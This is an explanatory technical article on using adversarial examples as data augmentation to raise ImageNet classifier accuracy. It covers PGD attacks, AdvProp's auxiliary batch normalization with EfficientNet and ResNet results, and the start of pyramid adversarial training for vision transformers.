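# Adversarial examples as training augmentation for ImageNet accuracy: AdvProp and pyramid adversarial training

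## Background: ImageNet accuracy and training on adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have long trained classifiers on such images as a defence, but on large datasets this has usually lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a training method that raised accuracy instead. Pyramid adversarial training, introduced in 2021, had the same aim for vision transformers, a newer kind of network. Both methods add adversarial examples to the ordinary training images, mainly to make the classifier more accurate.

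### ImageNet and its test sets

ImageNet-1K contains about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks are usually tested on a separate set of 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network ranks the correct class first. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unaltered images, from the ImageNet validation set unless another set is named. One point is one percentage point, or 500 validation images.

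Repeating the same training run gives a slightly different accuracy each time. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained the same 152-layer ResNet (a standard convolutional network) three times on clean images and got 78.91%, 78.96% and 78.87%. Three runs are few, but they suggest that a difference of a tenth of a percentage point means little. This matters because many of the reported gains are smaller than one point.

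Several other test sets measure how well a classifier copes with images unlike its training data:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Its score is the mean corruption error (mCE): for each corruption type, divide the network's total error by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, then average over the 15 types. Lower is better.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs that its makers picked because classifiers find them hard.
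- ImageNet-R holds paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure.
- ImageNet-ReaL keeps the original validation images but has new labels, more than one where an image shows several objects.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 classes.
- Stylized-ImageNet replaces the local texture of each image with that of a painting and leaves the overall shapes in place.

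These sets are much harder than the validation set. The AdvProp paper reports that a 50-layer ResNet with 76.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet gets 3.1% on ImageNet-A and 8.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, and has an mCE of 74.8 on ImageNet-C.

### How to make an adversarial example

The attacker can change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a very small radius is enough. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n while the change per pixel stays tiny, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size has far less effect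 because its contributions mostly cancel.

From this account they derived an attack that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make the prediction worse.

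Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps instead of one large one. For example, it might take five steps of size 1, within a radius of 4, on a photograph of a goldfinch in which one pixel has a value of 120.

1. Random start. The attacker adds a random amount between −4 and 4 to every pixel value. The 120 becomes, say, 122.
2. Gradient step. The attacker computes the gradient for the altered image and moves every value by 1 in the direction that raises the loss. The 122 becomes 123.
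3. Projection. The attacker returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit. The range for this pixel is 116 to 124. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 124 on the next step, and the step after that would give 125, which projection sets back to 124.

Gradient step and projection repeat until all five steps are done. In one line, with Π for the projection and α for the step size:

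$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack for training. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

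The single-step attack takes less computation, but a network can learn to classify single-step examples correctly without becoming robust in general. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on single-step examples. At a radius of 16, it correctly classified 73.9% of single-step adversarial images but only 1.5% of those from a multi-step version of the same attack. They also noticed that single-step examples built from the true label can leak that label, because the alteration is so predictable that the network learns to infer the label from it.

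A random-target attack changes what the attacker aims for, and it works with one step or with many. The attacker draws one of the other classes at random and moves the pixels so as to lower the loss for that wrong class:

$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{target})\big)$$

The formula doesn't use the true label, so the label cannot leak. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) gives a second reason to prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet. An untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one, which is hardly a meaningful failure.

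Each step of PGD needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training on n-step examples takes roughly n times as much computation as ordinary training. Training the ResNet-152 in the feature-denoising work with 30-step PGD took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

### Two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over the training images. Pure adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimizes the average of the worst loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause:

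$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch, training first attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images alone. The clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, because a zero perturbation is permitted. But the objective doesn't otherwise reward low clean loss, so training can reduce clean accuracy wherever that lowers the worst-case loss.

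Mixed training puts the clean images back:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Kannan and colleagues wrote the objective as this plain sum, as does the AdvProp paper. Other versions weight the two terms. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions and gave each of those 0.3 times the weight of a clean image. All of these objectives can be used to defend a model against attacks or solely to improve its clean accuracy. In the second case, the adversarial term is a form of data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a training set with cropped, flipped or otherwise modified copies of its images.

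### Batch normalization and other network parts

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a stable scale. For one channel of a layer, let z₁ to zₘ be the values that the channel takes over the current batch. The layer computes their mean and variance and transforms each value:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \gamma\,\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + \beta$$

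The constant c only prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance σ² are batch statistics, which the layer computes from the images in each training batch. At test time, it uses running averages of these statistics from training. The scale γ and offset β are learned parameters.

In plain mixed training, clean and adversarial images can pass through the same batch norm layers in the same batch and share one mean and one variance. Xie, Tan and colleagues reasoned that the two kinds of image have different distributions, and suspected that this sharing caused the accuracy losses in earlier work. They added an auxiliary batch norm, a second set of these layers used only for adversarial images. The second set has its own scale and offset as well as its own statistics, so a gain from adding it could come from either or both.

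Layer normalization uses a similar formula but takes the mean and variance over the features of a single image, or of one part of it, so the other images in the batch have no influence. Vision transformers usually use layer normalization. These networks cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and pass information between the tokens over many layers. The original design also includes an extra token, a learned vector called the classification token, and the network predicts the image's class from that token's final value.

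Dropout and stochastic depth are two common techniques for reducing overfitting, which happens when a network learns the training images too closely to do well on new ones. Both switch off parts of the network at random during training. Dropout sets individual values to zero, while stochastic depth skips whole layers or blocks.

### Why a gain was unexpected in 2019

By 2019 the record on clean accuracy was one of losses, some of them large.

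| Work | Dataset and network | Training images | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | half clean, half single-step | up to 16 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 7-step PGD only | 8 | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Xie, Wu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 30-step PGD only | 16 | 78.91% | 62.32% |
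| Xie, Tan and colleagues | ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | 5-step PGD only | 4 | 81.7% | 78.2% |

The rows differ in network, attack and radius, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each contributes. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) varied the share of clean images in ImageNet training against 30-step PGD at a radius of 16, but mainly to study robustness. Networks trained without clean images were the most robust, scoring 18.3 points above the baseline model under a 2,000-step attack, which gave defenders a reason to leave clean images out. Including clean images did not guarantee high clean accuracy. Kannan and colleagues used a mixed objective with an extra term that pulls the network's outputs for the two versions of an image together, and reported 72% for Inception v3. The same architecture reached 78.4% with ordinary training in the earlier work.

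There was also a theoretical argument that the loss might be unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of d further features is almost pure noise: it follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. The average of the weak features has variance of only 1/d, so with η = 3/√d its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Now let an attacker shift every feature by 2η. The mean of each weak feature moves from ηy to −ηy, and the average that was almost always right is almost always wrong. Their theorem makes this general for the problem: a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most

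$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

under such an attack. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% leaves at most 19% under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into natural error, which is the error on clean images, and boundary error, which comes from images that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across a decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, lets the user trade one off against the other.

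The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits how robust an accurate classifier can be. It does not imply that training on adversarial examples must reduce clean accuracy, since a network may learn something useful from them and remain easy to attack. In their experiments, however, clean accuracy fell as the training attack grew stronger, even when they mixed clean images into each batch. Their ImageNet tests used a reduced version of the dataset with a handful of broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

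Training on adversarial examples did improve accuracy on small datasets. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the test error from 0.94% to 0.84% with a loss that weighted clean and adversarial images equally. A larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial examples, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with them. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) perturbed each image to change the network's own current prediction as much as possible. This reduced the error from 1.11% to 0.64% on MNIST and from 6.67% to 5.81% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Random perturbations reduced the CIFAR-10 error only to 6.30%, so part of the gain came from choosing the direction of the perturbation adversarially.

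Virtual adversarial training needs no label to compute the perturbation, so it can be used on unlabelled images. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, it reached an error of 14.87%, against 18.56% for random perturbations. On house-number photographs with 1,000 labels, its error was 6.83%, against 8.41% for random perturbations. These gains did not carry over in any obvious way to fully labelled ImageNet.

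Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because adversarial training acts as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. On a small dataset, overfitting is the main problem, so the constraint helps. ImageNet networks of 2016 still made many errors on their own training images, so a further constraint could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. They recommended adversarial training for networks that overfit and for cases where security matters. Tsipras and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they varied the amount of training data. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it once there were enough. If this explanation is right, a network large enough to overfit ImageNet might benefit from adversarial training,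 but in 2019 this was a conjecture that no large-scale result supported.

### What robustness still costs

Training a model to resist attacks still lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of ordinary models with that of the 30 ImageNet models evaluated against attacks with a radius of 4 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. The robust models were on average 8.52 points less accurate than baselines of the same architecture. The differences ranged from 20.51 points below the baseline to 0.39 above it, with a median of 7.67 below. Under a strong standard attack, the robust models classified an average of 46.69% of images correctly.

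The same work also reports two comparisons that do not match architectures. On average, the robust models trail the best ordinary ImageNet model by 17.88 points and the median model on the public leaderboard by 9.48. The best model, CoCa, reached 91.0% after training on far more than ImageNet, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data, so the 17.88-point gap reflects differences in data and design as well as robustness. The matched gap of 8.52 points is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, though still a rough one. Bunzel took the baselines from published results without retraining any models, and for several standard architectures chose the accuracy from the original training recipe over that from a later, improved one. Where a robust model used a newer recipe, the matched gap may understate the loss.

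The mean clean accuracy of the robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Researchers are still working on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found on CIFAR-10 that using weaker perturbations for training images near a decision boundary raised clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. They built a method on this finding and tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are all much smaller than ImageNet-1K.

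## AdvProp's original experiments on convolutional networks

Before designing AdvProp, Xie and colleagues tested whether a network could learn anything from adversarial examples that would help it on clean images. They used the medium-sized B3 and the much larger B7 from EfficientNet, Google's family of convolutional networks. They trained each on adversarial examples alone for 175 epochs (passes through the training set), using 5-step PGD with a radius of 4, and then fine-tuned it on clean images for the rest of the schedule. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) gives 350 epochs as the default for EfficientNets, so the switch probably came about halfway.

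| Training images | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial only | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial, then clean | 81.5% | 84.8% |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the accuracy that B3 had lost, leaving it 0.2 points below ordinary training. B7 ended 0.3 points above ordinary training. These differences are small, and the paper mentions no repeated runs.

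Xie and colleagues attributed the accuracy lost in pure adversarial training to the mismatch between clean and adversarial images, which also led them to separate the batch norm layers. The fine-tuning result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it closely, because fine-tuning changes every weight as well as the batch statistics, and either change could have restored the accuracy. The researchers also suspected that fine-tuning overwrites some of what the network learned from adversarial examples, so they designed AdvProp to train on both kinds of image throughout.

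### The algorithm

Each AdvProp training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of clean images x with labels y.
2. Attack every image in the batch, with the network using its auxiliary batch norm layers. This gives an adversarial batch of the same size, with the same labels.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main batch norm layers and compute the loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
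5. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Write θ for the weights that both batches use, which include all the convolutions, and b for the scales and offsets of a set of batch norm layers. The quantity to minimize is then

$$L(\theta, b_{main}, x, y) + L(\theta, b_{aux}, x_{adv}, y)$$

Only the clean loss trains the main batch-norm scales and offsets, and only the adversarial loss trains the auxiliary ones. Both losses train the shared weights θ. At test time the network uses only the main batch-norm layers, so the adversarial examples can affect its predictions only through their effect on θ. PGD attacks through the auxiliary layers, so it increases the same loss that the training step then reduces.

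The paper's objective describes an untargeted attack, but the original runs may have used a targeted one. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares authors with the original, reports that its version, which uses less compute, required switching from a targeted to an untargeted attack.

A little arithmetic shows why shared batch norm layers might cause trouble. Suppose half the values in a channel come from clean images, with mean μ_c and variance σ_c², and half from adversarial images, with mean μ_a and variance σ_a². A shared layer would compute

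$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}$$

Suppose the clean values have a mean of 0, the adversarial values have a mean of 1, and both have a variance of 1. The shared mean is then 0.5 and the shared variance is 1.25. Before the learned scale and offset, the shared layer gives the clean values a mean of −0.45 and a variance of 0.8, where separate layers would give 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues argue that such inaccurate statistics could lower accuracy. This harm isn't certain, because the clean images undergo the same shift throughout training and the later layers could adapt to it.

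The auxiliary layers add about 0.5% to the number of parameters in B7 during training. They are not needed afterward, so the finished network has the same size and speed as an ordinary B7. But training with a 5-step attack takes about seven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training, according to Mei and colleagues.

### Networks and training settings

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used an automated search to find a small network, B0, and then enlarged it by a fixed rule. For a chosen size φ, the rule multiplies the number of layers by 1.2^φ, the number of channels per layer by 1.1^φ and the side length of the input image by 1.15^φ. Computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the other two quantities, so each increase of 1 in φ multiplies it by

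$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$$

B7 has about 12 times as many parameters as B0 and uses about 95 times as much computation per image. For their largest experiment, Xie and colleagues scaled the design up again to B8, which has 88 million parameters.

The experiments used Tan and Le's training settings, which already included several methods to reduce overfitting. The settings combined stochastic depth with dropout, whose rate rose from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7 because larger networks overfit more easily. They also included AutoAugment, a set of image transformations, such as rotations and shears, that an automated search had selected. AdvProp therefore had to improve on a strong baseline. By default, even the "clean" half of each AdvProp batch consists of images that AutoAugment has already transformed.

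The default attack was PGD with a radius of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a step size of 1. The number of steps was one more than the radius, except at radius 1, which used one step. Each network's baseline was the same architecture trained without adversarial examples.

### Clean accuracy and attack strength

AdvProp raised the best reported accuracy of all eight EfficientNets, B0 to B7. The table gives the results at each perturbation radius and the gain at the best radius.

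| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | Best gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% | +0.3 |
| B1 | 7.8 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.2% | +0.4 |
| B2 | 9.2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.3% | +0.2 |
| B3 | 12 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% | +0.2 |
| B4 | 19 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% | +0.3 |
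| B5 | 30 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | +0.6 |
| B6 | 43 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.8% | +0.6 |
| B7 | 66 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% | +0.7 |

With AdvProp, B7 classified a net gain of about 350 more images correctly out of 50,000, and its error rate fell from 15.5% to 14.8%, a relative reduction of 4.5%. B8's accuracy also rose by 0.7 points, from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the record for a network trained on ImageNet alone. AdvProp raised B6's accuracy to 84.8%, above the 84.5% of a B7 trained without it, and B6 needs only about half as much computation to classify an image.

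Chance could explain some of the smaller differences but probably not the gain on B7. The two versions of B7 have error rates of 15.5% and 14.8%, so they can differ in correctness on at most 30.3% of the images. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical chance error from testing on one particular set of 50,000 images, is therefore at most about 0.25 points. The gain of 0.7 points is nearly three times that. By the same cautious measure, a gain of 0.2 points on B2 or B3 could be luck. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report for any EfficientNet.

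The choice of baseline also matters with gains of this size. The 84.5% baseline for B7 is a fairer comparison than the 84.3% that Tan and Le report, which would make the gain 0.9 points. Tan and Le held out about 25,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. The AdvProp results derive from baselines without such a held-out set, according to *EfficientNets*, the notes that accompany Google's released code.

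Xie and colleagues describe the gain as proportional to network capacity. Their best results look more like a step, with gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points up to B4 and 0.6 or 0.7 points from B5 on. The pattern is smoother at a fixed radius of 4, where B0 lost 0.2 points, B1 and B2 were unchanged, and the gain grew from 0.1 points for B3 to 0.7 for B7.

The best attack strength rose with network size as well. B0's accuracy fell with every increase in the attack radius, from 77.6% to 77.1%, whereas B7 was most accurate at the largest radius in the table. With a still stronger attack, using seven steps and a radius of 6, B7 reached 85.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples.

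Larger networks seem to benefit from harder training images in general, not only from adversarial examples. *RandAugment* introduced a method that applies randomly chosen transformations to each training image, all at one adjustable strength. Cubuk and colleagues found that the best strength was 9 for a ResNet-50 and 17 for EfficientNet-B5, and the notes to Google's code recommend 28 for B7. In a more controlled test on CIFAR-10, the best strength rose steadily with width across seven otherwise identical versions of one architecture.

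Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, from 224 by 224 pixels for B0 to 600 by 600 for B7, so comparing them cannot isolate capacity as the cause. The ResNet experiments help separate the two factors because Xie and colleagues followed the standard ResNet recipe, which uses the same image size at every depth.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 77.1% | +0.4 |
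| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 78.9% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 79.8% | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 80.1% | +0.8 |

The gain again grew with network size, although mixed training without the auxiliary batch norm lowered the accuracy of all four networks. Another advantage of the ResNet experiments is that they all used the same attack, 5-step PGD with a radius of 4. For each EfficientNet, Xie and colleagues tried four radii and reported the best result, which they chose using the same 50,000 validation images used for the final score. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the result.

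This bias is probably small. The three ResNet-152 runs in the earlier feature-denoising work had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. If EfficientNets vary by a similar amount, the best of four equally good radii would look about 0.05 points better than it is. B7 gained at least 0.5 points at every radius, so selection cannot explain most of its improvement. The evidence is weaker for the small networks. B0 gained 0.3 points at one radius, 0.1 at another and nothing or less at the other two, so its improvement depends on choosing the right radius.

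The details of the attack mattered less than its strength. Xie and colleagues compared standard PGD with two variants, one without the random start and one without the projection that keeps each pixel within the radius. Even without projection, the perturbations stayed fairly small, because five steps of size 1 can move a pixel value by at most 5 from its starting point. B5 reached 84.3% with all three attacks, and B7 reached 85.2% or 85.3%. B3 gained 0.1 points with standard PGD, 0.2 without the random start and nothing without projection.

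### Comparison with other augmentation

AdvProp is a form of data augmentation, so it has to be compared with other forms that need less compute. Xie and colleagues trained each network with standard crops and other simple image changes, then added AutoAugment, AdvProp or both. All the AdvProp runs in this comparison used a radius of 4.

| Network | Standard augmentation | With AutoAugment (points) | With AdvProp (points) | With both (points) |
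|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.8% | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B1 | 78.8% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| B2 | 79.8% | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B3 | 81.0% | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| B4 | 82.6% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| B5 | 83.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| B6 | 83.7% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| B7 | 84.0% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

AutoAugment gave higher accuracy on B0 to B4 and AdvProp on B5 to B7. On B7, using both added 1.2 points, close to the 1.4-point sum of their separate gains, so the methods mostly correct different errors or at least don't interfere with each other. On B0, adding AdvProp to AutoAugment lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues argue that a weaker attack would close the gap on small networks. Their other results support this for the combination, since B0 reached 77.6% with AutoAugment and an attack radius of 1, 0.8 points above standard augmentation.

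Two months before the AdvProp paper appeared, Cubuk and colleagues reported that RandAugment outperformed AutoAugment on B7, with 85.0% accuracy compared with 84.4%. Standard augmentation reached 84.0%. RandAugment uses no adversarial examples and adds no passes through the network, so it needs much less compute than AdvProp, yet it came within 0.2 points of AdvProp on B7. The gap was wider on B5, where AdvProp reached 84.3% and RandAugment 83.9%.

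Differences in evaluation make this comparison less exact. The notes to Google's code list a B7 trained with RandAugment at 84.7% and one trained with AutoAugment at 84.3%, both with the held-out set. RandAugment's advantage over AutoAugment on B7 is 0.4 or 0.6 points, depending on the source, while adding AdvProp to AutoAugment gained 0.7 points. Xie and colleagues cite RandAugment but report no experiment that combines it with AdvProp, so their results don't show how much AdvProp would add to the better augmentation.

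The AdvProp networks also used more computation in training than the baselines did. They trained on an adversarial copy of every image, which took extra passes to create, while the baselines kept to the usual schedule. The experiments therefore measure what AdvProp adds to a fixed recipe, but they do not test whether a baseline would have gained as much from a comparable amount of computation, used for longer training or a larger network.

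Xie and colleagues also applied the idea of separate normalization to AutoAugment itself, on the grounds that rotated and sheared images also differ from ordinary ones. In this version, which they call fine-grained AdvProp, the main batch norm layers process images without AutoAugment, a second set processes images with it, and a third set processes adversarial examples. Compared with the default version, and with the best radius for each network in both cases, accuracy changed as follows:

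| Network | Default AdvProp | With a third batch norm | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.6% | 77.9% | +0.3 |
| B1 | 79.6% | 79.8% | +0.2 |
| B2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | +0.2 |
| B3 | 81.9% | 82.0% | +0.1 |
| B4 | 83.3% | 83.5% | +0.2 |
| B5 | 84.3% | 84.4% | +0.1 |
| B6 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 |
| B7 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0 |

The third set of batch norm layers raised B0's gain over ordinary training from 0.3 to 0.6 points but did not improve B6 or B7. The small networks may have benefited because their main layers now computed statistics from images like those in the test set. If so, part of the improvement did not come from adversarial examples, and separate batch norm layers might also help with other strong augmentations. Xie and colleagues recommended studying that possibility.

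### Results on harder test sets

The improvements were much larger on images unlike the training data. Four of the eight networks illustrate the range, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and AdvProp on the right:

| Network | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
| B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
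| B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4% → 34.4% | 20.8% → 24.4% |
| B7 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

The paper's introduction reports that AdvProp improves EfficientNet-B7 by 0.8 points on ImageNet, 9.0 on ImageNet-C and 5.0 on Stylized-ImageNet, but the detailed results show gains of 0.7, 6.5 and 4.8.

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet leave more room for improvement than the clean validation images, so gains in points can overstate AdvProp's benefit, and relative reductions in error are a fairer comparison. For EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and the error on ImageNet-A by about 11% each, and the error on Stylized-ImageNet by about 6%, compared with 4.5% on clean images. With the 7-point gain on ImageNet-A, the model classified about 525 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly.

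AdvProp also helped on distorted images, even for a network whose clean accuracy it barely improved. B3 gained only 0.2 points on clean images, but its corruption error fell by 5.1. Enlarging the network from B3 to B7 without AdvProp reduced that error by 3.5. This comparison may understate what B7 can do, because it normally takes much larger images than the ones used in the test. Xie and colleagues tested every network on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the size for which the distortions were made.

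Xie and colleagues took these results as evidence that AdvProp networks learn richer features and rely more on the overall shape of an object. Stylized-ImageNet tests the claim about shape most directly, because its images have their textures replaced. The gain on ImageNet-C may have a simpler explanation, since earlier work they cite found that adversarially trained networks are much more robust to high-frequency noise. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the gain on ImageNet-A, which consists of unmodified photographs. That gain depended heavily on network size. No network from B0 to B4 gained more than 1.5 points, while B5, B6 and B7 gained 5.0, 6.1 and 7.0 points.

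## Pyramid adversarial training's original experiments on vision transformers

AdvProp relies on batch normalization, which vision transformers lack. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the original vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, with a layer norm before every block. Layer norm normalizes each image separately, so there are no batch statistics to split between clean and adversarial images. AdvProp also gives each kind of image its own scale and offset, and this can carry over to layer norm. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) later tried it with duplicate layer norms in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*.

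Adversarial examples were still worth trying on these networks, because ViTs overfit ImageNet easily and Kurakin and colleagues had recommended adversarial training for networks that overfit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and that a larger ViT did worse than a smaller one. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues found in *How to train your ViT?* (2021) that well-chosen augmentation and regularization helped about as much as ten times more training data.

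In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of mixed training on ViTs. PixelAT uses ordinary per-pixel perturbations, with the AdvProp settings of five steps and a radius of 4. PyramidAT, their new method, perturbs the image at several spatial scales at once.

### Perturbations at several scales

The flexibility of a per-pixel attack becomes a problem when the perturbation is large. Adding 40 to every pixel value in a photograph of a goldfinch brightens the image but leaves the bird as easy to recognize as before. Measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), this change is ten times as large as the largest perturbation that moves each pixel value by at most 4. An attacker who could move each pixel value by 40 in either direction could make an equally large change that hides the bird's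 outline and markings. The label "goldfinch" would then be wrong or useless, and training on it could harm the network.

PyramidAT therefore allows large changes only if they are uniform over a square of pixels, and keeps independent changes to single pixels small. Write x̃ for a training image after ordinary augmentation. On the 0 to 255 scale, the adversarial image is

$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\Big(\tilde{x} + \sum_{s \in S} m_s \cdot \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon_s,\,\varepsilon_s]}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

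S is the set of scales. At scale s, all pixels in a square of s by s share one value of the perturbation δ_s for each colour channel. The inner clip limits that value to ε_s, the multiplier m_s enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the result a valid image. By default the scales are 32, 16 and 1, the multipliers are 20, 10 and 1, and ε_s is 6 at every scale. For a 224 by 224 image this gives:

| Side of square (pixels) | Multiplier | Largest change to a pixel value | Number of squares | Free parameters (three colours) |
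|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 120 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 147 |
| 16 | 10 | 60 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 588 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 224 × 224 = 50,176 | 150,528 |

Take one pixel of the goldfinch with a red value of 120. If the attack sets the shared red values to +2 at scale 32 and −1 at scale 16, and the pixel's own value to +3, the new value is

$$120 + 20 \times 2 + 10 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 153$$

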